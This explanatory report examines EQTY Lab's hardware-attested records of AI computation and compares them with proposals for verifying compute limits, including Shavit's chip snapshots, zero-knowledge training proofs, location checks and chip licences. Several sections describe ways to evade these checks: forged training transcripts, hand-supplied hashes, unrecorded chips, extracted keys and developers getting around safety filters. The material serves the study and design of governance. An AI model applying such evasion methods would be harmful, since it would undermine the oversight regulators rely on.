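# EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute and the verification of frontier AI development

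## What EQTY Lab's hardware-attested records contain and prove

EQTY Lab is a Los Angeles company that sells software for keeping signed records of how organisations build and run AI systems. Jonathan Dotan founded it in 2022, according to NSFOCUS's *RSAC 2025 Innovation Sandbox*, a profile from another security vendor. On 18 December 2024 the company announced Verifiable Compute, which it called the first hardware-based system for governing and auditing AI work (EQTY Lab, 2024). The product relies on security features that Intel and NVIDIA build into their data-centre chips, and issues certificates about AI training, benchmark tests and inference (running a finished model).

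EQTY Lab sells mainly to businesses and public agencies that have to satisfy auditors. Researchers in AI governance are interested because training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, or "compute", which inspectors can count and which can produce evidence about their own use. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that countries that agreed to pause or restrict AI training would each have an incentive to cheat, so good means of checking would make a treaty more feasible. He adds that the technical tools are not yet ready to deploy. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.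 The subjects included confidential computing, the technology underneath EQTY Lab's product.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash completely, and with a sound modern function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a dataset today and show next year that a given file is the same dataset, without publishing the data. However, anyone who can guess the file's contents can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the published hash.

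A digital signature on a statement shows that the holder of a particular private key signed that exact statement. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. People can sign false statements, so a valid signature is evidence only of who made a claim.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. Intel's *Confidential Computing* describes an arrangement in which the customer holds the decryption key and the cloud provider cannot read the data. TEEs also support remote attestation, which gives an outsider a statement of which hardware and software are running, signed with a key held in the chip.

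Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the general procedure. A prover wants to convince a verifier that a public program *f*, given an input *x* and perhaps a secret input *s*, produced the result *r*. When *f* loads, the TEE computes a measurement *m*, which is a hash of the program. Once *f* has finished, it asks the TEE for a signed document that contains *m* together with a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The verifier then makes three checks:

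- that the signature leads back, through a chain of certificates, to the chip maker or cloud provider;
- that *m* matches the hash of the published program;
- that *d* matches the input and result the verifier received.

Jin and colleagues simulated attacks on their own system by altering the program, the signed document or the result, and verification detected all 210 attempts.

The verifier can rely on *d* only because the code of *f* is public, so anyone can check that *f* hashes its real input and output. A program that accepted ready-made hashes from elsewhere would get an equally valid signature, but that signature would prove much less. This difference is important for EQTY Lab's product.

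### One record, step by step

A record begins with a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a TEE. EQTY Lab's announcement names Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and a feature called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The security firm CENSUS tested TDX with NVIDIA GPUs on Google's cloud, and its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) traces how the evidence is produced. The virtual machine first produces a local report containing a measurement of the machine's initial contents, several registers that software can extend during and after start-up, and 64 bytes of free space. Nobody outside the machine can check this report directly, so a separate enclave on the same processor turns it into a "quote" and signs it with a key that Intel's certificates authenticate.

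The virtual machine then brings a GPU into the protected zone. EQTY Lab lists NVIDIA's H100 and H200, and the later Blackwell generation. The GPU has its own attestation, which, according to NVIDIA's *User Guide*, verifies the integrity and authenticity of the GPU's hardware and firmware. This attestation does not record the calculations the GPU performed, so evidence about them has to come from the software in the virtual machine that sent the work to the GPU.

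Ordinary quotes do not cover all of that software either. The values that CENSUS reproduced described the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the start-up configuration. They do not include a training script loaded after start-up unless software inside the machine measures the script and adds it. EQTY Lab's main contribution is to address this gap. Its software hashes the data, code and outputs of each step, and a component that the company calls a notary signs the resulting statements.

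The hardware can vouch for the notary's signature only if the notary's key is tied to a TEE. The usual method is to put the public key, or its hash, in the free space of the hardware report. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) lists a public key among the things this space can hold. It is a draft specification from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA engineers. Similarly, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, the hardware-signed report contains the public half of a virtual security module's signing key. EQTY Lab's notary probably uses a similar method.

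The software then gathers the signed statements into a manifest, a file that links each output to the code and inputs behind it. Finally, it anchors the manifest on Hedera, a public ledger that a council of companies governs. Hedera (2024) describes the anchor as a verifiable timestamp. It shows that the manifest existed by a certain moment and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. The timestamp has some value if researchers later discover a flaw in the chips.

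Intel and NVIDIA make the hardware security features, and EQTY Lab writes software that uses them. The publicity makes this easy to miss. The company speaks of "on-silicon" governance, and TelecomTalk's *EQTY Lab, Intel, and Nvidia Launch Verifiable Compute AI Framework* reported a notary "embedded directly in hardware". But Anand Pashupathy of Intel wrote in *Verifiable Compute* that EQTY Lab had built on Intel's confidential computing technologies and that the product can integrate with Intel's attestation service. Another firm could write similar software for the same chips. Because the records depend on the chips, they inherit every weakness of the chips.

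CENSUS found that the core attestation steps worked as expected, but that part of the firmware was opaque to outside inspection. Intel also holds the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, and could in principle use it to certify another key. Anyone who relies on a quote is trusting Intel not to do so. Kostal and colleagues note that their combined CPU and GPU result describes the machine only at the moment when the evidence was collected. Their draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Large training runs depend on such fast links, so the draft's base case fits a single protected workload much better than a frontier training cluster.

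### What the developer tools record

EQTY Lab's documentation for its Python toolkit is more concrete than its announcements. A developer creates a signer, writes the marker `@compute` above a function, runs the function and exports a manifest. EQTY Lab's *Basic Workflow* demonstrates this with a small function that joins a system prompt, a user prompt and a temperature setting into one text. EQTY Lab's *Compute* states that the marker captures the computation "along with its declared inputs and produced outputs".

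The word "declared" matters because the same page documents functions that let a developer set the hashes of the inputs, outputs and code by hand. Developers can have good practical reasons to do this. EQTY Lab's *Spark Parquet Input* recommends recording the file on disk when a program has loaded the data into memory in a form that does not hash reliably. In its example, the developer passes the function the data in memory and the path of a file, and the toolkit hashes the file. Nothing in the example code prevents a dishonest developer from supplying a file other than the one the data came from, and the record would look the same.

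The choice of signer matters even more. EQTY Lab's *eqtylab/integrity* (2026), the open-source library for signing and storing such statements, enables three signers by default, all using software keys on the developer's own machine. "signer-vcomp-notary" is optional, as are the signers for YubiKey devices and other key stores. A YubiKey protects the key from theft but does not monitor the computation.

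The optional notary is very likely the hardware-backed one from the announcement. "VComp" is the company's abbreviation for Verifiable Compute, and a companion library with the same prefix, EQTY Lab's *@eqtylab/vcomp-verify-js*, validates attestation reports from Intel TDX, AMD's equivalent and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. But EQTY Lab's *Signer*, the page that documents the option, describes it only as a remote signer that the toolkit reaches at a web address. The page does not specify whether the service runs in a TEE, or whether it examines the machine that sends it a statement before signing. A notary that signs any hash it receives would prove only that it received the hash. To prove that the computation took place, the notary or other measured software would have to do the hashing itself, or check the attestation of the software that did.

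A record without the notary is still useful. EQTY Lab's *@eqtylab/integrity-js* documents the two checks that the company's viewer runs in a web browser. One recomputes a statement's hash and compares it with the identifier inside the statement. The other confirms that the credential refers to that statement and that the signer's key produced the proof. An auditor learns from these checks that a particular key holder made the claims and that nobody has edited them since, which is an improvement on a PDF. But without the notary, there is no independent witness. A record signed with a software key could come from a laptop on which no training ever happened and still pass both checks.

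### The MindEye2 demonstration

Tina Morrison, who joined EQTY Lab after 17 years in the US federal government, presented the fullest public example of the product in use at a FAR.AI event in 2025. As a regulator of health technology, she had received test reports as PDFs, some of them made of screenshots, and had little means of verifying them. In her talk, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, she showed records for MindEye2, a research model that uses scans of a person's brain activity to reconstruct images they have seen. Brain scans are sensitive medical data, so the example suits a method that promises verification without disclosure.

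The auditor used a viewer called Lineage Explorer, which displays the pipeline as a graph. It showed that the computations had run on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina, which data had gone into the model, and which benchmarks the model had passed. The underlying manifest did not include the contents of the model or the data. Morrison said that her team had verified the benchmarks without reproducing the pipeline or handing the information to a third-party auditor.

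If the hardware notary signed these records and the auditor knew what software the measurements stood for, the demonstration supports the conclusion that the recorded training step produced a model file with a particular hash, and that the recorded benchmark code gave a particular score when run on that file. Without such a record, the auditor would have had to obtain the model and the scans and repeat the work, or take the developer's word.

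The records could not reliably show whether the developer had trained the model on some of the benchmark's own test images, which would inflate the score. Comparing hashes would reveal this only if the training and test files were identical, and a developer could avoid that by merging the test images into a larger file. The evidence for the location is also weaker. The Intel claims that Kostal and colleagues list include an identifier for the physical platform but no field for a place, so "North Carolina" presumably came from the data-centre operator or a register of machines. Morrison also described the product as adding proof of "governance, correctness, and computation" to ordinary attestation. "Computation" is accurate, but "correctness" is accurate only in the sense that the recorded program ran unaltered, since a program with a mistake yields an equally valid record.

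### Cost, speed and evidence of use

Morrison put the overhead at 10% of compute. She gave no measurements and told the audience that the subject was outside her expertise. The figure is plausible for a TEE, but overhead varies with the workload. Jin and colleagues measured delays of 25% to 38% for a chatbot agent and its safety filter in Amazon's TEE.

The other number in circulation, a speed-up of 400,000 times, goes back to a press release of July 2025. In it, EQTY Lab (2025) credited a "roadmap" of hardware-backed tools with gains of over 400,000 times "compared to conventional methods", but named no method or benchmark. Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) narrowed the comparison to "conventional cryptographic methods", while a banner on the same page advertised the figure as a performance improvement on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Readers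 could take the banner to mean that AI models run 400,000 times faster, but nothing suggests that they do.

The baseline is most likely the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly which reveals nothing else about it. Such proofs require no trust in a chip maker, and although they were long far too slow for large models, they have become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times that of the plain computation. Even a method with no overhead would therefore be at most about 95 times more efficient than FlashProve, and one that adds 10% would be roughly 64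 to 86 times more efficient. The claimed factor of 400,000 could hold only against a baseline at least 400,000 times less efficient than the plain computation. Attestation is still much more efficient, but for inference the current gap is a factor in the tens.

The launch date is also uncertain. EQTY Lab stated in December 2024 that it had delivered the product to its first clients that month, naming their sectors but not the clients. Hedera wrote the same day that the launch would be in the first quarter of 2025. In November 2025, Hedera wrote that EQTY Lab "has launched" the product, but on the same page it also referred to "its launch in 2026" as still to come. These dates may refer to pilots, a general release and a version for newer chips, but the companies do not explain the differences on these pages.

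There is some evidence of deployment, most of it from the company and its partners. SCAN, a British cloud provider, described itself in the July 2025 release as the first infrastructure provider to deploy Verifiable Compute on Blackwell, and EQTY Lab used SCAN's machines for its own development. The consultancy Accenture "will be testing and deploying" the product, according to the same release. In March 2026 EQTY Lab (2026) announced a related product for supervising AI agents, with a demonstration and a roadmap. Public software registries provide a small independent check. DepScope's *@eqtylab/vcomp-verify-js* (2026) dates the first version of the hardware-verification library to 28 January 2026 and counts about 300 downloads a week, which developers' own automated builds could explain. This evidence is consistent with a working product in early use, but it doesn't show that anyone has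 used the system while training a frontier model.

### Four claims that a record can seem to support

When a manifest passes every check, an auditor who concludes that the AI system has been verified is accepting several claims, some better supported than others.

Attestation best supports the claim that a particular environment ran. A valid quote shows that a genuine Intel processor started a virtual machine with certain measured contents, and a GPU report does the same for NVIDIA's hardware and firmware. The auditor has to trust both manufacturers and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

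Attestation can also show that certain code ran on certain inputs and gave a certain output, provided that the hashes were computed by measured software that the auditor can inspect. EQTY Lab's notary seems designed for this. If a developer typed in the hashes or chose which file the toolkit hashed, the record is only a signed declaration. An auditor should therefore ask which signer produced a manifest and how the hashes got into it. Even when the hashes are reliable, the records cover only the computations that somebody chose to record.

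The records don't prove that the labels are true. In the Spark example, the developer names the input "customer-input-parquet", but could also have written "licensed medical images" or "data without personal information". The hash identifies the file, but to judge whether the label is accurate, someone must have the file or trust a person who has examined it.

A record also does not establish that the code is safe. Jin and colleagues similarly conclude that proof that a safety filter ran is not proof of safety, because the filter can make mistakes and a malicious developer can learn to get around it.

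## Checking that no forbidden training run took place

A valid record is evidence that some computation took place, but a government that forbids training runs above a certain size needs evidence that no such run took place. This is much harder to provide, because a company could show perfect records of its permitted work and leave out the rest. The evidence has to be complete, meaning that it covers all the relevant computation and not only what the company chose to record.

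*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) contains the first published detailed design for this kind of evidence. Its basic idea is that a company can show it ran no forbidden job by accounting for the jobs its chips did run.

### Shavit's design

The rules Shavit considers could limit a model's training data, its scores on dangerous tasks or, most simply, the total compute used to train it. Compute is measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The prover could be a company accountable to its own government or a state accountable to other states.

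Shavit assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", which will cheat if it benefits, but only if it can still appear compliant. Under this assumption, a high chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, and refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. The design offers little protection against a state willing to break an agreement openly.

The design has three parts, and the first is on the chip. A large model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a portion of them. Shavit wants the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, to pause the chip at random moments, copy this portion to storage and compute its hash. The prover keeps the copy. The firmware either saves the hash of this weight snapshot in memory that only it can write to, or sends the hash to a server that the verifier trusts. If the moments were not random,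 the prover could swap in innocuous weights just before each snapshot. The chip must also reject firmware that the chip's maker has not signed, or the prover could install a version that logs nothing.

A snapshot can identify a training run because it contains millions or billions of numbers. Even if each number were rounded to a single bit, there would be more than 2 to the power of a million possible snapshots. A run with different starting weights, settings, data or data order would almost never produce the same numbers.

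In the second part, the prover therefore stores a training transcript for each job. The transcript contains the settings, the ordered data and a series of checkpoints, which are intermediate copies of the full weights. For every snapshot, the prover must produce a transcript that leads to it. Shavit thinks it plausible that a false transcript would be very hard to construct, but he does not prove it.

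Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, and small hardware differences would make the results drift apart. Shavit therefore adapts proof-of-learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for proving who trained a model. The verifier picks a few pairs of checkpoints that are *k* training steps apart and retrains only the stretch between each pair. It accepts a stretch if ‖W − W′‖, the distance between the recorded checkpoint W and the retrained checkpoint W′, is smaller than a tolerance ε that allows for hardware noise. To protect trade secrets, both sides would do this on a cluster that they both trust and that has no outside connection, and the verifier would see only hashes elsewhere.

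This is the weakest part of the design. Other researchers soon found ways to fake transcripts that passed the original check. Forgery is even harder to prevent in Shavit's setting, because his prover knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the run itself cost. He suggests several ways to make forgery harder, such as having the chip log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows yet what the snapshots will contain. This does not obviously work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem.

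The third part is a register of chips, since snapshots don't help if the prover owns chips the verifier doesn't know about. An international body would track each chip from the factory to its current owner. Shavit thought this was feasible because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of the registered chips, checking each serial number and reading each log. They would also look for damage, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation but usually leaves marks.

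### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula for the number of chips *s* to inspect in each monitoring period is:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

Here p is the desired probability of detection, H the compute threshold, a the FLOP one chip can do in a day, C the number of chips the prover owns, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, T the length of the run in days, and Tₘ the length of the monitoring period.

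For example, suppose the threshold is 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute that Google used for its 2022 model PaLM. The prover owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100s, each capable of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and both the run and the monitoring period last 30 days. The run then occupies about 988 chips, or 1% of the stock. At 0.1 snapshots a day, each of these chips has a 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, chance of having logged at least one snapshot. A single random inspection therefore has about a 0.94% chance of finding evidence. To bring the chance that every inspection misses below 10%, the verifier needs about 245 inspections a month, or 2,980 a year.

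Strictly, the guarantee applies to runs of twice the threshold, because a snapshot from the first 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP would show only a run that was still within the rules.

The number of inspections grows with the stock of chips and falls as the threshold rises. Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP. This requires roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, this takes about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

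NVIDIA lists its newer Rubin GPU at four times the H100 speed that Shavit used in his main examples. With 10 million Rubin GPUs, his formula gives about 309 inspectors for the same threshold, or about 24 if the threshold rises to 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The staffing looks manageable in either case, and the firmware, the transcripts and the register are probably harder problems.

### How an EQTY Lab manifest compares

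EQTY Lab's manifest most resembles the training transcript, because it can link signed hashes of the settings, data and checkpoints. If a developer recorded every stretch between two checkpoints as a separate computation, an inspector could pick stretches at random and rerun them. If measured software in a TEE had computed the hashes, the inspector might need fewer reruns, because attestation would be evidence that the recorded code had turned one checkpoint into the next. This would strengthen a method that forgers have beaten before. The developer would still have to store the checkpoints, because the inspector can't resume training from their hashes.

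The product has no counterpart to the snapshots. Shavit's firmware would interrupt the chip whatever its owner was doing, whereas EQTY Lab's toolkit records only the functions that the developer marks. EQTY Lab advises developers to include marked functions "when you want a manifest to tell a coherent end-to-end story". That is sensible advice for a company documenting its product, but a company hiding a training run would leave the relevant functions unmarked. The launch announcement, which AIwire (2024) reprinted, describes an audit certificate that the product can issue for a compliant system. A forbidden run would have no certificate, but the lack of a certificate wouldn't show that a run had taken place.

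The records are also not backed by a register of chips. Attestation can show that a genuine chip did the work, but not how many other chips the owner has. Shavit recognises that voluntary disclosure has the same limit, because a company that published hashed transcripts would not prove that it hadn't trained other models in secret. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) raises a similar objection to cryptographic proofs of training, which depend on the operator's cooperation.

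A rough calculation, which is not Shavit's but uses his figures, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a company owns 100,000 H100s and has perfect records for 90,000 of them. In 30 days at full use, the other 10,000 can do:

10,000 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 30 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training jobs do not use chips fully, but even at 40% utilization the total is about 10²⁵ FLOP. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that this is roughly the EU AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk. With Rubin GPUs, both totals would be four times as large. Perfect records for 90% of the chips would therefore still leave room for a training run large enough to matter to regulators.

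A defender of the records could reply that this is a gap in the law, which software cannot be expected to fill. If companies had to record every job and an independent register listed every chip, the 10,000 chips would stand out because they had no records. Shavit's design similarly requires the prover to keep a transcript for every job on a sampled chip, however small, because otherwise the verifier cannot tell whether a snapshot came from a small job or a huge one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also proposes to support negative claims through "compute accounting", which presumably means comparing the recorded work with what the chips could have done.

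This is a good reply, and such a duty would narrow the gap considerably. But the owner could still claim that the 10,000 chips had been idle or running climate models. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing on the same chips, and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt at first. For the chips that his system does monitor, an inspector can check the owner's claim against the log. With manifests alone, the inspector would have a working chip but no evidence either way. To make the claim checkable, the chip would have to log its work whether or not the owner wanted it to, or its firmware would have to block unrecorded jobs.

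### Whether TEEs can handle frontier training

Hardware-backed records of a frontier training run also require the run to take place inside TEEs. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current implementations are typically unsuitable for practical large-scale training, or for inference with frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes.

Traffic between chips is a large part of the problem. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a common arrangement in which every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different data. During each training step, the GPUs pass their results around a ring until they all have the same total. The TEE treats everything outside the chip packages as unsafe, so the sender must encrypt each message and the receiver must decrypt and check it. The number of these exchanges grows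 with the number of GPUs.

With only four GPUs, a training step took on average 8.68 times as long as without the protection. For GPT-2-XL, a small model by today's standards, it took 41.6 times as long. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced that to 3.03 times. These measurements suggest that Morrison's figure of 10% does not apply to training across several GPUs, at least on the hardware that Lee and colleagues tested.

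Newer hardware may do much better. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, combines 72 GPUs in one rack and extends confidential computing across all of it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-unencrypted performance at that scale, but this is a manufacturer's claim. A rack is also still small compared with a frontier cluster. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, as many GPUs as about 228 such racks hold. NVIDIA also has a solution for several machines, but a session description from the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, still describes it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system.

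EQTY Lab would also have to adapt its product, which it launched on Intel processors, because the NVL72 uses NVIDIA's own. The workshop's conclusion may soon be out of date for a single rack, but it probably still holds for the largest training runs.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training compute

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker's keys, but the direct approach, proving every step of the training, is far too slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the computation needed to prove low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on while the main model stays fixed. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The proof has to account for every intermediate value, and for a model of 7 billion parameters a single step involves about 2.9 terabytes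 of GPU memory in total. A frontier run has millions of steps and a much larger model.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving a property of the finished model. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer proves the model's score on it. This order would close the loophole in EQTY Lab's MindEye2 demonstration, where a developer could have trained on the benchmark's images. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. But because the proof leaves out the training steps, it doesn't show how much compute they used.

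Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do try to prove the amount of compute. In their design, the developer first publishes a hash that fixes the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights, along with a cap on total FLOP. During training, the GPUs hash intermediate results at every step, and network taps provide independent evidence. The auditor then picks steps at random. For each one, the developer repeats the calculation from stored weights and proves that sampled values match the published hashes and follow from the declared procedure. If an error affects 1% of the entries in a result, checking 4,605 random entries has only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing it.

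Each proof also includes a running total of FLOP, F(t) = F(t − 1) + the FLOP of step t. Once the total exceeds the cap, the developer can no longer produce a valid proof.

Sampling makes this much cheaper than proving everything. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1, mostly because the GPUs would have to do their arithmetic in a fixed order to make the results exactly repeatable. Nobody has built the full system. The paper lists 13 open problems and estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The riskiest item is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust the weights, for a model with at least a million parameters. According to the paper, this has never been demonstrated. That presumably refers to a proof of the chip's actual floating-point arithmetic,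 since the fine-tuning proofs above already cover backpropagation in a converted form.

The design also covers only the initial training of "dense" models, which use all their weights for every word. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word. The paper describes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning as increasingly important at the frontier.

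Even a finished version would count only the FLOP of the run the developer declared. It would miss a second run on other chips, and the verifier would still need something like Shavit's register and inspections to find that run.

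## Rules enforced by the chip itself

Inspections and proofs can reveal a forbidden training run only after it has started. Another approach is to build the rule into the hardware, so that a chip reports how its owner uses it or stops working when the owner breaks the rule. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls such functions hardware-enabled mechanisms. They can be placed in AI chips, network cards and switches, and some would need only new firmware on existing hardware.

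Some of these mechanisms only report. A chip could sign a statement of where it is, how much computation it has done or which other chips it is connected to. Location reports would also let an owner show that it still has the chips it bought. Shavit's logging firmware also only reports. Other mechanisms restrict the owner, for example by stopping a chip whose licence has expired or by limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed. When a report reveals a breach, it is up to a court or a government to respond. Restrictions take effect at once, but they give whoever sets them a lot of power over other people's computers.

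### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The main method of checking a chip's location is to time signals sent to it and back. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent comes from a chip at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Beijing could not pass a 10-millisecond check from a server in Singapore.

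The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could install it in a computer near the landmark, and that computer would pass the check. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expect better physical protection of the key to make such checks much more trustworthy.

In the United States, location checks are closer to becoming law than the other mechanisms. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to make such smuggling harder. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed it among three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the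 annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills to the defence package on 3 December. These are probably the same three bills. As of 4 December, congressional leaders were expected to release the text within days, and the act was not yet law.

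The act may not lead to checks by the chips themselves. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that on-site audits would count as one. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so a smuggler could prepare for them. A 2025 U.S. House draft listed another alternative, in which an American company certifies that it still controls the chips. The committee's requirement also applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not cover chips in American data centres.

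Chip makers have given conflicting indications of whether they could comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the mandates (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

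### Licences that run out

Two American research institutes published the main early proposals for restrictive mechanisms in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a security module that would stop a chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, proposed a similar scheme called offline licensing.

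Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs it. The chip then handles it as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that its maker signed the firmware. The firmware then looks for a licence in the chip's memory.
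2. The firmware checks that the licence names this chip, that its serial number is higher than that of any licence already used, and that the signature is the regulator's.
3. If the licence passes, the firmware records the serial number and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance. Without a valid licence, the chip does no computation.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence.

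Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under seven days.

The regulator stops a chip by declining to renew its licence. Petrie and colleagues explain in their 2025 report that this works better than a remote "stop" command because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. An owner who blocked the regulator's messages would also block new licences, and the chip would stop when its current licence ran out.

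The chip also needs a record of used licences that the owner cannot reset. Petrie suggests using tiny fuses that the firmware can permanently burn. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare. If each week-long licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years. Longer licences would fix this, but a regulator would then have to wait longer for a misused chip to stop.

In 2024, Petrie thought that existing chips could support the scheme within a year, because the documentation for NVIDIA's H100 implied that the chip had the most important security features. Physical attacks could still defeat the scheme, though they might be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design for future chips, with thousands of small security blocks that each check for authorisation, so that an attacker has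 no single part to target.

RAND also proposed limiting the links between chips. In a "fixed set", chips exchange data at high speed within a pod but only slowly with anything outside it, which makes it hard to combine pods for a large training run. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways around this. An attacker who compromised a few chips could use them to carry training results between pods, and better methods of decentralised training may need less bandwidth.

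### Flexible guarantees

Offline licences and fixed sets each enforce one simple rule, while flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are meant to enforce rules that nobody has written yet. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set the standard that there should be no technically viable way to bypass the check without making the device permanently inoperable.

In Petrie and colleagues' design, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second computer, the guarantee processor, which has access to all the data and instructions going in and out. To enforce a cap on training compute, the guarantee processors would attach signed receipts to the results that chips pass to one another. If three chips contributed *X*, *Y* and *Z* FLOP to a result, the next receipt would record a total of *X* + *Y* + *Z*. A processor could certify that the total was below a limit *L* without revealing the total,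 or block any operation that would exceed *L*. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys and could also burn fuses to make the chip useless.

The guarantee processor could also certify that a chip had been idle. This would help in the earlier case of 10,000 chips without records, because the owner could no longer just claim that the chips had done nothing. It works only for chips inside the system, so Petrie and colleagues still expect to need a register of chips and occasional inspections.

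They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect it to take several years, with compromises on security at first. They leave open who sets the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. One option in between is a "binding commitment", a rule that the owner adopts voluntarily but cannot remove for a fixed period. Other parties can verify that the rule is in place.

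### EQTY Lab's gate and Verifiable Runtime

EQTY Lab sells two products that also enforce rules. The December 2024 announcement of Verifiable Compute describes a "governance gate", which halts any AI system that does not satisfy mandatory controls. According to EQTY Lab, the gate can also alert the customer's other software, with connectors for ServiceNow, Databricks and Palantir.

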